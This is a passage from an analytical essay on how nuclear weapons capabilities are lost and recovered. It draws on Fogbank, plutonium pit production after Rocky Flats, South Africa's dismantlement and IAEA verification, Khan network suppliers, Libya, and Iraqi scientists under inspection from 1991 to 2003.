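The yards also changed in ways that had little to do with skill. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) found that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, investment in equipment also rose and the ships became more likely to develop fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. In the published version of the paper (Thompson 2001), including the investment data changed the estimates of learning. If the yards learned less than economists had thought, the figures for how fast they forgot are doubtful too, because both come from the same productivity records.

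An organisation can lose experience because its people get out of practice or because they leave, and the standard model combines both losses in one number. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated them using records of ambulance companies and their workers. They found that individual skill decayed considerably, but that turnover caused about twice as much loss. Ambulance work differs greatly from weapons production, so the ratio may not apply there. The finding still suggests that the rate at which one factory retains experience will be a poor forecast for another that treats its staff differently. Benkard's figure comes from an industry in which falling orders led to layoffs, and it would presumably have been higher if Lockheed had paid its assembly workers to stay.

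Strikes show what happens when workers stop but management stays. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes how economists looked at production costs for two airliners, the L-1011 and the MD-80, in the months before and after strikes. Supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike and soon returned to normal. The economists conclude that an organisation forgets less if its managers know how to do the production work. But most of the strikers also came back, so the strikes are better evidence about a pause with the team intact than about a closure.

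How fast skills fade also depends on where the knowledge was held. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, a study of manufacturing suppliers, found that quality gains faded less when suppliers had built the knowledge into technology than when it lay in routines or people. Gains from improving the production process faded, while those from quality assurance did not. This suggests that a weapons programme that had automated its difficult steps would keep more of its capability, provided it also kept the machines.

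### Costly production and failed production

All these studies measure how efficiently an organisation does something it can still do. Lockheed needed more hours to build an L-1011 in the late 1970s, but it still produced working aircraft. The model has no term for being unable to build one at all. The cost formula also fails close to zero experience, where it predicts an unlimited cost for the first unit, even though every shipyard finished its first ship.

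A government that wants a few weapons may not care about efficiency. If a restart needs three times the labour per unit, the government can hire more people or accept fewer weapons, and the date of the first one may hardly change. Forgetting matters more when it affects a step that has to work. If workers forget one such step in a process of forty, the plant can fail to produce anything usable, even though an average rate of forgetting would show a loss of only 2 or 3 per cent.

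### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989, by which time the last original W76s had been built. The government later closed the Fogbank facility. Around 2000 it decided to refurbish the warheads to last another thirty years, which required more Fogbank.

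The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone with experience of producing it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported this in *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009).

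NNSA saw the danger early. It planned to build the new facility well ahead of time so that staff could relearn the process, to practise on a small surviving pilot plant, and to develop a substitute material in case they failed. The auditors found that the agency carried out this plan badly. Construction delays used up the time set aside for relearning. The substitute was cheaper to make, but computer simulations could not show conclusively that it would behave the same way inside the warhead, and the United States no longer conducted the explosive tests that might have settled the question.

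The new facility eventually produced Fogbank, but some of it had quality problems that nobody could explain at first. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains that a modern cleaning process was removing an impurity that had once been present in one of the ingredients. The original workers had made good material for years without knowing that the impurity was essential, so their records did not mention it.

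The auditors put the cost of the Fogbank problems at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. That delay is measured against the schedule and understates the time the government needed to recover the capability, which was nearer to eight years from the decision to refurbish. Building the plant took up part of that time, and weak management added to it. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008 and the last in December 2018, so the recovered process was good enough for a decade of production.

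Better records or keeping its experts would have helped the agency with many smaller difficulties in making Fogbank again, but the people who ran the original process could not have recorded or taught a fact they did not know. The old process had kept working because the plant continued to buy the same ingredient and treat it in the same way. Fogbank therefore differs from MacKenzie and Spinardi's case for uninvention, which depends mostly on people who know more than they can say, because nobody had the important knowledge.

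Fogbank also shows that a determined owner can recover a lot without the original team. The new staff had money, a pilot plant, old warheads to take apart and laboratories that could analyse the material. A state that had destroyed its weapons under inspection would have no old examples to compare with its new product, so it might not find out that the product was wrong.

### Plutonium cores after Rocky Flats

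Rocky Flats, outside Denver, made the plutonium cores of American warheads, called pits. Jonathan Medalia's 2014 Congressional Research Service report, *U.S. Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production Options for Congress*, puts the plant's Cold War output at 1,000 to 2,000 pits a year. Federal agents raided the plant in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes, and it stopped making pits later that year. The government intended to restart production but gave up the idea in 1992, after President George H. W. Bush ended production of the W88, the missile warhead that needed the pits. Contractors then demolished the plant and finished cleaning up the site in 2005.

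In December 1996 the Department of Energy gave Los Alamos the job of making plutonium cores. The laboratory had made the first cores in the 1940s, had continued to make small numbers for research and nuclear tests, and had a working plutonium building. Even so, it did not produce a core of the required quality until April 2003, and NNSA did not accept one for the stockpile until 2007. Los Alamos had changed some of the manufacturing methods, so scientists had to show, without an explosive test, that its cores would perform like those from Rocky Flats.

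The restart therefore took just over six years from the decision to a good core, and more than ten years to a core the government would put in a weapon. Measured from the closure of Rocky Flats, the figures are 14 and 18 years. The estimate Ritchie cites, of 12 years or more, was about right or a little optimistic.

Los Alamos had made about 30 cores for the W88 by 2011, never more than 11 in a year. Then production stopped again. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted much of the work in the plutonium building because of concerns about criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2017 that most of the laboratory's criticality safety specialists had left before the halt. The laboratory could not operate safely without them, but a count of skilled machinists would have missed them because they did not make cores. Restarting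 all the work took years.

NNSA announced the next core for the stockpile in October 2024. It was for a new warhead, the W87-1, so the staff had to do more than repeat their 2011 work. By then Congress had required the agency to make 80 cores a year by 2030. Under the agency's 2018 plan, Los Alamos would reach 30 a year in 2026 and a second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, would make the other 50. In 2021 NNSA acknowledged that it would miss the 2030 date and estimated that it would finish the Savannah River plant between 2032 and 2035. It later moved the target for Los Alamos to about 2028. The Government Accountability Office (2023) found that the agency still had no comprehensive schedule or cost estimate for the effort. On this timetable, in 2026, 37 years after Rocky Flats stopped production, the United States can make acceptable cores at one site but has yet to reach 30 a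 year, and it is still building the second plant.

Lost skill probably explains only a small part of those 37 years. Congress refused to pay for a large new core factory in the mid-2000s, and the Obama administration postponed another plutonium building at Los Alamos in 2012. The government had little reason to hurry because it had thousands of cores in storage, and in 2006 the JASON group of scientific advisers concluded that most types would last at least a hundred years. A state that had no weapons left and badly wanted some would have more reason to fund the work quickly.

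Los Alamos took about six years to make one good core, but after more than three decades the United States has not regained even a tenth of Rocky Flats' output. The six-year figure is more relevant to an outsider worried about a first bomb. A state with lower standards may need less time, because American rules on safety, quality and certification added work that a government in a hurry might skip.

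### What records, staff and practice preserved

Records preserved the outline of each process and the standard that the product had to meet. The Fogbank team could therefore tell that its material was wrong, and Los Alamos could compare its cores with specifications and decades of nuclear test results. The records left out details that had seemed too ordinary to write down or that nobody had noticed.

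Staff who stayed could restart work quickly and handle problems that the instructions did not cover. The clearest evidence is the strikes and how much turnover hurt the ambulance companies. Retaining people who never do the work is less useful. In *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, Buffett (2013) warned that Livermore was failing to pass on its designers' judgement before they retired, though her account of that judgement relied largely on MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews.

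Continued practice preserved the most knowledge, including knowledge the staff did not know they had. Los Alamos could take over from Rocky Flats because it had never entirely stopped making cores. But it had made only a few at a time, which did not prepare it to run a factory. This is consistent with the model, in which a small output supports only a small stock of experience.

Some practice has to continue even after a programme ends. Buffett gives the example of Germany, which had decided to give up nuclear power and was struggling to keep enough experts to run and regulate its reactors safely until the last one closed. A state that gives up nuclear weapons similarly needs people to guard its plutonium, store it and perhaps process it for disposal, and this lawful work will keep them practised in handling the material. An inspector who wants the dismantling done safely has to accept that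 it preserves part of the residual capability.

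## South Africa: six bombs dismantled and the staff dispersed

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its government wanted to eliminate the capability, whereas the United States spent decades trying to recover what it lost at Rocky Flats. South Africa did most of the dismantling in secret, so outsiders had to work out afterwards what had existed and whether any was left.

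### From the decision to the disclosure

South Africa had completed six devices and part of a seventh when the programme ended. One of the six was a demonstration model that no aircraft could deliver. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, trace the ending to September 1989, when the new president, F. W. de Klerk, told his senior advisers that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear weapons programme. In November a committee of officials from the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Corporation (which made the uranium) and Armscor (the state arms company that built the weapons) recommended dismantlement, and the cabinet agreed. The pilot enrichment plant, the Y-plant, stopped producing highly enriched uranium that month. On 26 February 1990 de Klerk gave the written order to end the programme.

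Armscor began taking the weapons apart in July 1990. De Klerk chose to dismantle one complete device at a time, so South Africa kept a deterrent until the last one was gone. Destroying half of every device first would have disarmed the country faster, but Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist who audited the work, thought the slower method would also help the team get used to the decision. The staff melted down the uranium and sent it back to the Atomic Energy Corporation at night. The last of it arrived on 5–6 September 1991, eight weeks after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ten days before its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect. Getting rid of the arsenal took less than two years, after sixteen years spent building it (Horton 1999, *Out of (South) Africa*).

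According to David Albright's 1994 account for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, the detailed drawings, photographs and main non-nuclear parts still existed after the uranium had gone. Staff began destroying them in 1992. They had shredded most of the classified documents by 24 March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament about the weapons, and went on destroying less important parts into 1994. At Armscor's weapons plant, workers had already removed walls and broken up the concrete floor of the uranium section so that the government could plausibly deny that the programme had existed. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq if it disclosed the programme earlier.

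The IAEA suspected a weapons programme long before the speech, even though the government had cleaned its weapons plant down to background radiation. Inspectors first arrived in November 1991, and South Africa had to declare its uranium to them. The stock included a large amount of weapon-grade metal, for which a country with one research reactor and one power station had little obvious use. Western intelligence also told the agency about a disused building at Pelindaba, the main nuclear research centre, where the programme had tested a uranium core in the 1970s. South Africa had no duty to declare the building, because the treaty covers facilities that exist when a state joins, but it let the inspectors in when they asked, and in October 1992 they found old test equipment there.

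### Reconstructing the uranium

The IAEA's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations* (1992) records that the agency's General Conference had asked the director general to check that South Africa's declaration was complete as well as correct. For the uranium, this meant working out how much the Y-plant had ever made and comparing the total with what was in store.

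The method depends on uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. An enrichment plant moves uranium-235 around but does not create or destroy it, so the two sides of this balance should agree:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the products + uranium-235 in the waste + uranium-235 lost or stuck in the plant

If the right-hand side is too small, somebody may have hidden some of the product, or the plant may have measured something badly. A measurement error is most likely in the waste, because there is so much of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has left behind 300 tonnes of waste uranium. If its records misstate the uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, the balance is off by 30 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form could be enough for a bomb.

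*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes the verification work and was written by three of the officials responsible for it. The team spent months comparing operating and accounting records from the years of production and analysing the type and quantity of the material itself. They needed South Africa's help because much of the evidence was in closed plants and old operating archives.

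The IAEA's first result, reported in September 1992, was an "apparent discrepancy" in the Y-plant's uranium-235 balance, which the agency said might come from flaws in the plant's accounting. The plant's history made this explanation believable. A chemical reaction had shut it down in August 1979, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. It never reached its design output, and for part of the time it was making reactor fuel.

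The operating records mattered because an estimate based only on the plant's capacity would have been far too high. ISIS calculates that the Y-plant might have made about 60 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year if it had made nothing else. Leaving out the shutdown, it ran for about ten years between producing its first highly enriched uranium in 1978 and stopping in 1989, which would give 600 kg. ISIS estimates that the actual total of uranium suitable for the weapons was about 400 kg. Without records of breakdowns and fuel orders, an inspector could not have told whether the other 200 kg had never been made or had been hidden. Horton's best estimate is 550 kg, perhaps because he includes uranium enriched to a lower level for the research reactor.

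By September 1993 the IAEA had found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount the Y-plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration. Barletta and Ellington write that the General Conference accepted the inventory as complete. In a resolution published by the IAEA, the conference was more guarded. It took note of the director general's report and asked South Africa to continue its policy of full transparency. That wording fits the evidence better, because the balance showed only that the declared stock was about the right size, within errors that could not be eliminated.

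### What the shredded papers would have shown

After the disclosure, South Africa invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). About a dozen people worked on the uranium. The agency's rules did not allow its staff to learn weapon design on the job, so only an inspector who already had clearance from a nuclear-armed state could examine the designs. The IAEA had one, the American engineer Robert Kelley. He writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the team confirmed South Africa's declarations were correct.

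Completeness was harder to verify. A. J. Buys of the University of Pretoria says in a 2011 workshop paper that destroying the documents and hardware beforehand made verification more difficult (Buys, *Workshop on Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear Proliferation*). With a full set of workshop orders and drawings, inspectors could have checked the number of weapons against the number of parts made. Instead they had the remaining equipment, the buildings and what former staff told them.

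The uranium balance partly made up for the missing papers. If all the highly enriched uranium was accounted for, there was none left for the core of an undeclared eighth bomb. No similar check could rule out that an engineer had kept a copy of a drawing. Answers to questions about foreign help and more advanced designs also depended on what people said and what evidence survived. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* quotes an inspector who saw no sign of Israeli involvement in the weapons, but this is weaker evidence because most of the papers that might have mentioned it are gone.

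Shredding the drawings made a restart harder, because a new team would have to work out the design again, but it also made the programme's history harder to prove. South Africa could have avoided this trade-off by letting inspectors use the papers and then destroying them in front of the inspectors. It took this approach with its two test shafts in the Kalahari desert, which Armscor filled with concrete in July 1993 while the IAEA watched.

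The IAEA then lost most of its own evidence. According to Kelley, the director general had all records of the visits kept in one place and told the team not to inform member states, so there was no second copy. By 2004 the agency could find almost none of the detailed records or photographs. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Kelley rebuilt much of the story from memory nearly three decades later, and he is the only person who examined the evidence for many of its details.

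### The uranium and the civil industry

South Africa dismantled its weapons but kept the uranium from them. *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* distinguishes dismantling a weapon from the "disposition" of its fissile material, the steps that keep the material from going back into weapons (Chalmers, 2015). Storage counts as disposition under this definition, though it is easier to reverse than mixing the material with ordinary uranium or sending it abroad.

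A 2015 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, summarised by BusinessTech, found that the stock at Pelindaba, held in a former silver vault, could still fuel half a dozen bombs and that South Africa had refused repeated American demands to give it up. The IAEA can check the stock, so a government that diverted it to weapons would run a high risk of detection. Theft is a separate risk. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that four armed men broke into Pelindaba in November 2007, entered a control room and shot an off-duty worker, while guards stopped a second group elsewhere on the site. The intruders escaped without taking any uranium. South Africa has since spent millions of dollars on security there.

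The civil nuclear industry also stayed. It includes a research reactor, which switched to low-enriched fuel, and the two power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town. The weapons programme had grown out of this industry, partly with American help. More than ninety South African scientists and technicians had trained at US nuclear installations. Enrichment came closest to disappearing. By September 1992 South Africa had removed the units of the Y-plant that made the most highly enriched uranium. According to ISIS, the plant's success had depended mainly on scientists and technicians who spent years solving problems by trial and error, including one with compressor seals that they could not buy abroad. Some in the industry have since lobbied to restart enrichment for reactor fuel, according to NTI. That would be legal under inspection and would rebuild a skill that a weapons programme needs.

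Because the uranium already exists, a restart would take about as long as relearning the skills and re-equipping a workshop. The simple design would help. Armscor made its first device in April 1982 but did not have one that met its own safety and reliability standards until August 1987, and a government in a hurry might skip some of those five years. But even an engineer who was 25 when the programme ended in 1989 would be about 62 in 2026, so the old team's experience would be much harder to draw on than it was in 1995.

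### Four hundred staff and what they knew

Published figures for the workforce range from about 200 to about 1,000, mostly because they count different groups. Buys studied the people who had worked in the two units that dealt directly with nuclear explosives, one in the atomic energy organisation and one at Armscor.

| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took part over the life of the programme | About 1,000 | Barletta and Ellington; Horton |
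| Staff of the two units that worked on nuclear explosives | About 400 | Buys |
| Armscor's weapons workforce when the programme ended | 300, about half of them directly on weapons | ISIS |
| Staff with weapons-specific knowledge that might help another country | About 220 | Buys |
| Support staff and suppliers with some relevant skill | Probably thousands | Buys |

Buys estimated that 220 of the 400 staff were scientists and technicians whose knowledge was specific to nuclear weapons. But when he asked former staff, only about a quarter said they had knowledge or skills so specialised that nobody outside the programme would want them, which would be about 100 people if the same share applied to all 400. Many of the others were mechanical or electrical engineers with ordinary trades.

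Few of the staff knew the whole programme. Managers told people only what their own jobs required and gave cover stories for the rest. They told workers at the Y-plant, for example, that the highly enriched uranium was for the research reactor, which was partly true. This secrecy limited the knowledge any one person could sell, but a restart would have needed to bring back many of the staff.

South Africa ended the programme during sharp cuts in defence spending, so the arms industry had few other jobs to offer. About 40 per cent of the staff were laid off with the standard severance package. Many thought this unfair because they saw themselves as a special case. Buys surveyed former staff in 2004 and received 118 replies. Of the people who had been laid off, 63 per cent became unemployed or retired, and 71 per cent were "very dissatisfied". Only a tenth of those who resigned were unemployed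 afterwards. Most of those who joined another firm earned at least as much as before.

The survey probably makes the group look more settled than it was. Personnel files were more than a decade out of date, so Buys found people through a list of 255 contacts kept by an informal club of former employees. Someone who had moved abroad, broken with old colleagues or sold information was less likely to be on the list, and even less likely to return a questionnaire.

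Horton reports two incidents. In one, sixteen nuclear weapons and missile technicians threatened to sell sensitive information to the highest bidder unless Armscor paid them a million dollars in unemployment benefits. In the other, managers learned that two workers planned to steal nuclear material and dismissed them, and the authorities kept watch on them. Horton does not say how the dispute over the money ended, and the interviewees he lists are Americans, not the technicians or their managers. The technicians' demand came to about $62,500 each. The total was roughly a seventh of what the programme had cost to run in its last year, so better severance terms would have been cheap by comparison.

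Denel, a state-owned company that took over much of Armscor's manufacturing, converted the weapons buildings to commercial work, but there was less of this work than the company had hoped. In 1993 South Africa also made it a crime for its citizens to help develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but neither measure reached everyone with useful skills.

### The suppliers who worked for Khan

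The best-documented leak came from the programme's suppliers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had built his country's enrichment programme with centrifuge technology stolen from the Netherlands and equipment from a network of mostly European firms. Once Pakistan could make its own centrifuges, he used the network to sell to other countries, including Libya. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a fast rotor, which the Y-plant's process did not use.

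Buys traces three men in the network's South African branch back to the old enrichment programme:

- Gerhard Wisser, a German, ran Krisch Engineering, which represented two German manufacturers in South Africa and supplied commercial equipment for the enrichment plants.
- Daniel Geiges, a Swiss, was Wisser's chief engineer.
- Johan Meyer, a South African, had worked for the state enrichment corporation. He left in 1980 to start his own company, which supplied it with piping.

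Their contracts ended when the enrichment plants were finished in the mid-1980s. Gotthard Lerch, who had worked for one of the German manufacturers, then hired them to supply centrifuge technology abroad. Krisch provided equipment to Pakistan from 1986 to 1995, according to NTI. For the Libyan order, which ran from 1999 to 2003, Wisser subcontracted component manufacturing to Meyer's firm, Tradefin Engineering.

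The scheme came to light after October 2003, when authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and took it into an Italian port. South African police arrested all three men in September 2004. In 2007 a court convicted Wisser on seven counts, covering exports to Pakistan and the work for Libya. It gave him an eighteen-year sentence, suspended for five years, and fined him millions of dollars. Geiges, who was terminally ill, received a suspended thirteen-year sentence and died in 2008. Prosecutors did not charge Meyer, because he cooperated.

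Not all of this resulted from the dismantling. Krisch was selling to Pakistan three years before de Klerk took office, and the men lost their South African contracts because construction finished. They knew how to make and obtain precision equipment for an enrichment plant and had contacts in the trade, so they did not need to know how to build a bomb. Buys left suppliers out of his survey of the 400, and even a complete register of the weapons staff would have missed them.

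There may have been a more direct connection to Khan's network. Kelley writes that Somchem, an explosives and propellant factory near Cape Town, had been an important supplier of centrifuge technology and kept a large reserve of it after the programme ended. In 1993 the former weapons plant was making magnets suitable for centrifuges. Kelley says only that this work may have benefited the network.

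### Libya: a programme that others had built

Libya was a customer in this trade, buying centrifuges, parts and a plant to put them in. Khan also supplied drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive device. South Africa's engineers had spent years learning to make enrichment work, whereas Libya tried to buy the capability ready-made and had few people who could assemble, run or repair the equipment.

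Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It told the IAEA that it had never put uranium through the centrifuges and had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon drawings. A government giving up a programme has a reason to make it sound small, but inspectors did find much of the equipment still in boxes.

American and British teams removed the drawings and centrifuge equipment in early 2004, while the IAEA checked what was leaving. Russia took back fresh highly enriched fuel it had supplied for Libya's research reactor. The reactor and a stock of unenriched uranium stayed, as did the scientists and technicians, whose experience was mostly in civil research. Inspectors could not rule out that somebody had copied the drawings, but a copy would have been of limited use to people who could not evaluate the drawings.

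Shipping the equipment out therefore removed a much larger share of Libya's capability than it would have of South Africa's. To restart, Libya would have had to buy almost everything again, and by then governments had exposed Khan's network and begun arresting its suppliers.

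## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: scientists kept on after the weapons were gone

Iraq lost its nuclear facilities and weapons-usable material after the 1991 Gulf War but kept many of its scientists in government jobs, whereas South Africa kept its weapons uranium and dispersed its staff. Iraq had never finished a nuclear weapon. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that it had restarted its programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. The scientists' continued presence helped make that judgement plausible.

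### What Iraq had built by 1991

The fullest account is *Nuclear*, part of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. After Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in June 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. It set up an enrichment office in January 1982 but took few serious steps until about 1987, when it began to spend heavily. One group worked on separating uranium isotopes with electromagnets and another on centrifuges. German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad in 1988, and European firms agreed to supply manufacturing technology and equipment.

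By early 1991 the programme had several thousand staff, but the electromagnetic plant had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium. The centrifuge team had one machine running on a test stand, and the weapon designers were still working on their first design. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to make a single bomb from research reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. Iraq was not ready to enrich or recover the uranium, or to build the weapon.

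Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge work, planned to use 50 machines for this. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security says in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit* that Iraq was "still many years" from operating a centrifuge programme. Iraq had money, trained people and foreign suppliers, but purchased equipment does not replace skill, as the Soviet and British attempts to copy the American bomb had shown. The war cut the effort short after three or four years of serious work, so nobody knows how quickly the staff would have learned.

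### What inspectors removed and how they watched the rest

Bombing in 1991 wrecked most of the main nuclear sites, but the centrifuge research centre survived because the planners did not know about it. The UN Security Council then told the IAEA to eliminate the programme. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, left out most of the programme. At the end of May Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, ordered staff to collect and hide anything that showed Iraq had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

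Iraq admitted more each time inspectors found something. In the summer of 1991, inspectors seized parts for electromagnetic enrichment, and Iraq acknowledged a large enrichment programme. In September they seized documents about weapons work, and Iraq acknowledged the site where it had meant to develop and assemble the bomb. When Kamil defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over a large collection of papers and equipment, and it seems to have cooperated more fully from then on.

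In January 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the agency had destroyed, removed or disabled most of Iraq's equipment and buildings relevant to making nuclear weapons by the end of 1992, and had taken the highly enriched uranium and plutonium out of the country by early 1994 (*The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). He said that by December 1998 the agency was confident it had missed no significant part of the programme, though it did not claim absolute certainty.

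Long-term monitoring was meant to detect any restart of the weapons programme. Inspectors kept a record of machines and materials with both civilian and weapons uses, put seals or cameras on some of them and made unannounced visits to check the rest. They also looked for work at undeclared sites by sampling rivers, plants and air for traces of radioactive material and by driving radiation detectors around the country. Monitoring stopped in December 1998, when inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes. For the next four years the agency had little information beyond satellite pictures, and ElBaradei acknowledged that it could reach no conclusion about that period without returning to Iraq.

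Counting objects also had limits. When inspectors returned in late 2002, 32 tonnes of a high explosive they had left under seal was missing. Iraq said most of it had gone to cement plants for quarrying. The agency found no sign of any other use, but had no technical way to measure how much explosive a quarry had used.

### The teams that stayed together

Iraq formally dissolved the main nuclear weapons organisation in March 1992. Its staff went to the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the state arms factories, and to universities, the electricity authority and the Atomic Energy Commission. A senior scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that people often moved to a new company together. By the late 1990s most of the chemists were at one state company, the materials scientists at another and the centrifuge staff at a third. Some of their new projects used skills similar to those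 used in the weapons programme.

Iraq's reason for these moves is unclear. One scientist said the aim was to keep researchers together for a future weapons programme. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran the commission from 1997, said people went where their skills were needed. The Survey Group thought the moves were consistent with either explanation and found no clear evidence of Iraq's intention. Iraq was rebuilding its power stations and factories under sanctions, so it would have wanted its best engineers for that work in any case, and moving them in teams would have been convenient.

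Iraq did not keep the teams intact. In 1997 Huwaysh abolished the extra pay that former weapons staff had received. Many scientists left the Atomic Energy Commission in 1999 because conditions there had become so poor, until Saddam raised salaries and forbade the rest to leave. Many of the senior people had become directors of state companies and presumably did less technical work. Professors were leaving the universities for better-paid jobs in industry, so Huwaysh began paying for university research. His commission sponsored about 40 such projects in 1997 and about 3,200 in 2002, few of which can have had much to do with nuclear weapons.

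### The documents in Obeidi's garden

Obeidi kept a set of centrifuge drawings and some key parts buried in a barrel in the garden of his Baghdad home. He gave them to American officials after the invasion. The CIA (2003) announced that he had described them as a complete template for rebuilding a centrifuge programme. It added that IAEA inspectors had interviewed him as recently as 2002 without learning of them. The Washington Times (2003) reported that David Kay, a former inspector who was then advising the CIA, told CNN that he could not have found them either, and that no normal international inspection would have.

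The agency had reported in October 1997 that it was troubled by gaps in the centrifuge papers, and Iraq had never handed over a full set of the German documents. Inspectors compared the papers they had with the work the centrifuge team had done and could tell that there should be more, but not whether Iraq had destroyed the rest or who might have it.

Obeidi said the concealment was part of a secret plan to restart the programme when sanctions ended. A review in the CIA's journal, *The Bomb in My Garden*, describes a 1991 order from Kamil to keep plans and equipment that Obeidi had already hidden. The order fits Kamil's known instruction that a senior scientist should keep one set of all the nuclear documents. According to the Survey Group, Saddam's son Qusay reportedly confirmed the order in 1992, and nobody contacted Obeidi about it afterwards. Another former weapons scientist doubted that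 any order existed, and Saddam's scientific adviser, Amir al-Sadi, said that people who kept such things at home were acting on their own. The investigators could not show that the government still remembered the barrel or planned to use it.

According to Mother Jones (2005), Obeidi told Kurt Pitzer, the journalist who later co-wrote his book, that the nuclear programme had been dead since inspections began in 1991. The cache would still have helped a restart, because without it engineers would have had to reconstruct from memory the details the Germans had supplied. But even with the drawings, the suppliers and the Germans' help, Obeidi's team had run only one machine on a test stand.

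A second scientist also hid papers and parts, from the electromagnetic programme, near his home in the 1990s. He had received no specific order to do so, but believed his superiors knew. Inspectors sometimes found documents when they searched private houses. On 16 January 2003 they recovered about 2,000 pages on lasers and uranium enrichment from another scientist's home. The pages were his personal files and described only work or sites the agency already knew about.

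### Interviews and lists of names

Inspectors also tried to track the people who had worked on the programme by asking Iraq for their names and current workplaces. ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) that by mid-February 2003 Iraq had listed more than 300 people, including the senior scientists the agency already knew about. He wanted more names from the lower ranks. Inspectors could visit a workplace without warning to check whether the person was there and what the building was for.

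The list was weaker evidence than an inventory of machines, partly because Iraq had written it. A missing machine leaves purchase records, a foundation in the floor or a supplier abroad who remembers the order, but a junior engineer whom Iraq left off the list might leave no trace for inspectors to find. Even a correct entry showed only where someone worked, not whether he had hidden anything in his garden.

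Interviews should have filled some of these gaps, but the people interviewed had good reason to be afraid. The first three scientists the agency asked to see alone refused. Four others then agreed but taped the conversations, which meant the authorities could ask to hear the tapes. Two people finally spoke with neither an escort nor a recording in the ten days before ElBaradei's report of 7 March. The agency was planning to interview scientists outside Iraq, where they might speak more freely.

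Inspectors learned very little when a scientist refused a private interview, since one with nothing to hide had as much reason to fear the meeting as one working on a bomb. They learned not much more from a denial. Obeidi would truthfully have denied that there was a live programme, and he said nothing about the barrel. The agency therefore used interviews mainly to get claims it could check against documents and sites.

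### From retained expertise to a revived programme

The argument that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme began with its know-how. According to a pre-war history on exportcontrols.info, Iraq's knowledge would allow it to restart "at fairly short notice". The history cited a 1993 CIA estimate that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. Iraq had also built its first programme in secret while the IAEA was inspecting its declared reactors, then lied about it until inspectors produced the evidence. Nobody had been able to check since 1998, and the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision, had given it more money.

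Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, magnets and carbon fibre, all of which can be used in centrifuges, and some of this buying broke sanctions. Several governments had also received documents describing a sale of uranium by Niger. Iraq already had experienced centrifuge engineers and a history of concealment, so its attempts to buy these materials made it look very much as if it had a centrifuge programme.

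By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. ElBaradei's report that day, the last of the three in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* series before the war, dealt with the purchases one at a time:

- **Tubes.** Iraq said that it wanted the tubes to copy an imported artillery rocket. It had asked for surprisingly tight tolerances, but the records showed that engineers had measured a few of the original rockets and that several committees had since altered the figures. The agency thought it very unlikely that Iraq could have adapted the tubes for centrifuges.
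- **Magnets.** None of the magnets that Iraq had declared could go straight into a centrifuge, and a contract for a production line seemed reasonable on economic grounds.
- **Uranium.** The Niger documents were not authentic.

Less than two weeks before the invasion, ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He also said that industry had deteriorated at most of the sites because foreign help had gone, many skilled Iraqis had left and nobody had maintained the equipment properly. His report shows a better way to use evidence about expertise. The agency thought that Iraq probably still knew how to make centrifuge magnets, so it decided to keep watching the equipment that could make them, but it did not treat the knowledge as a sign that anyone was making them.

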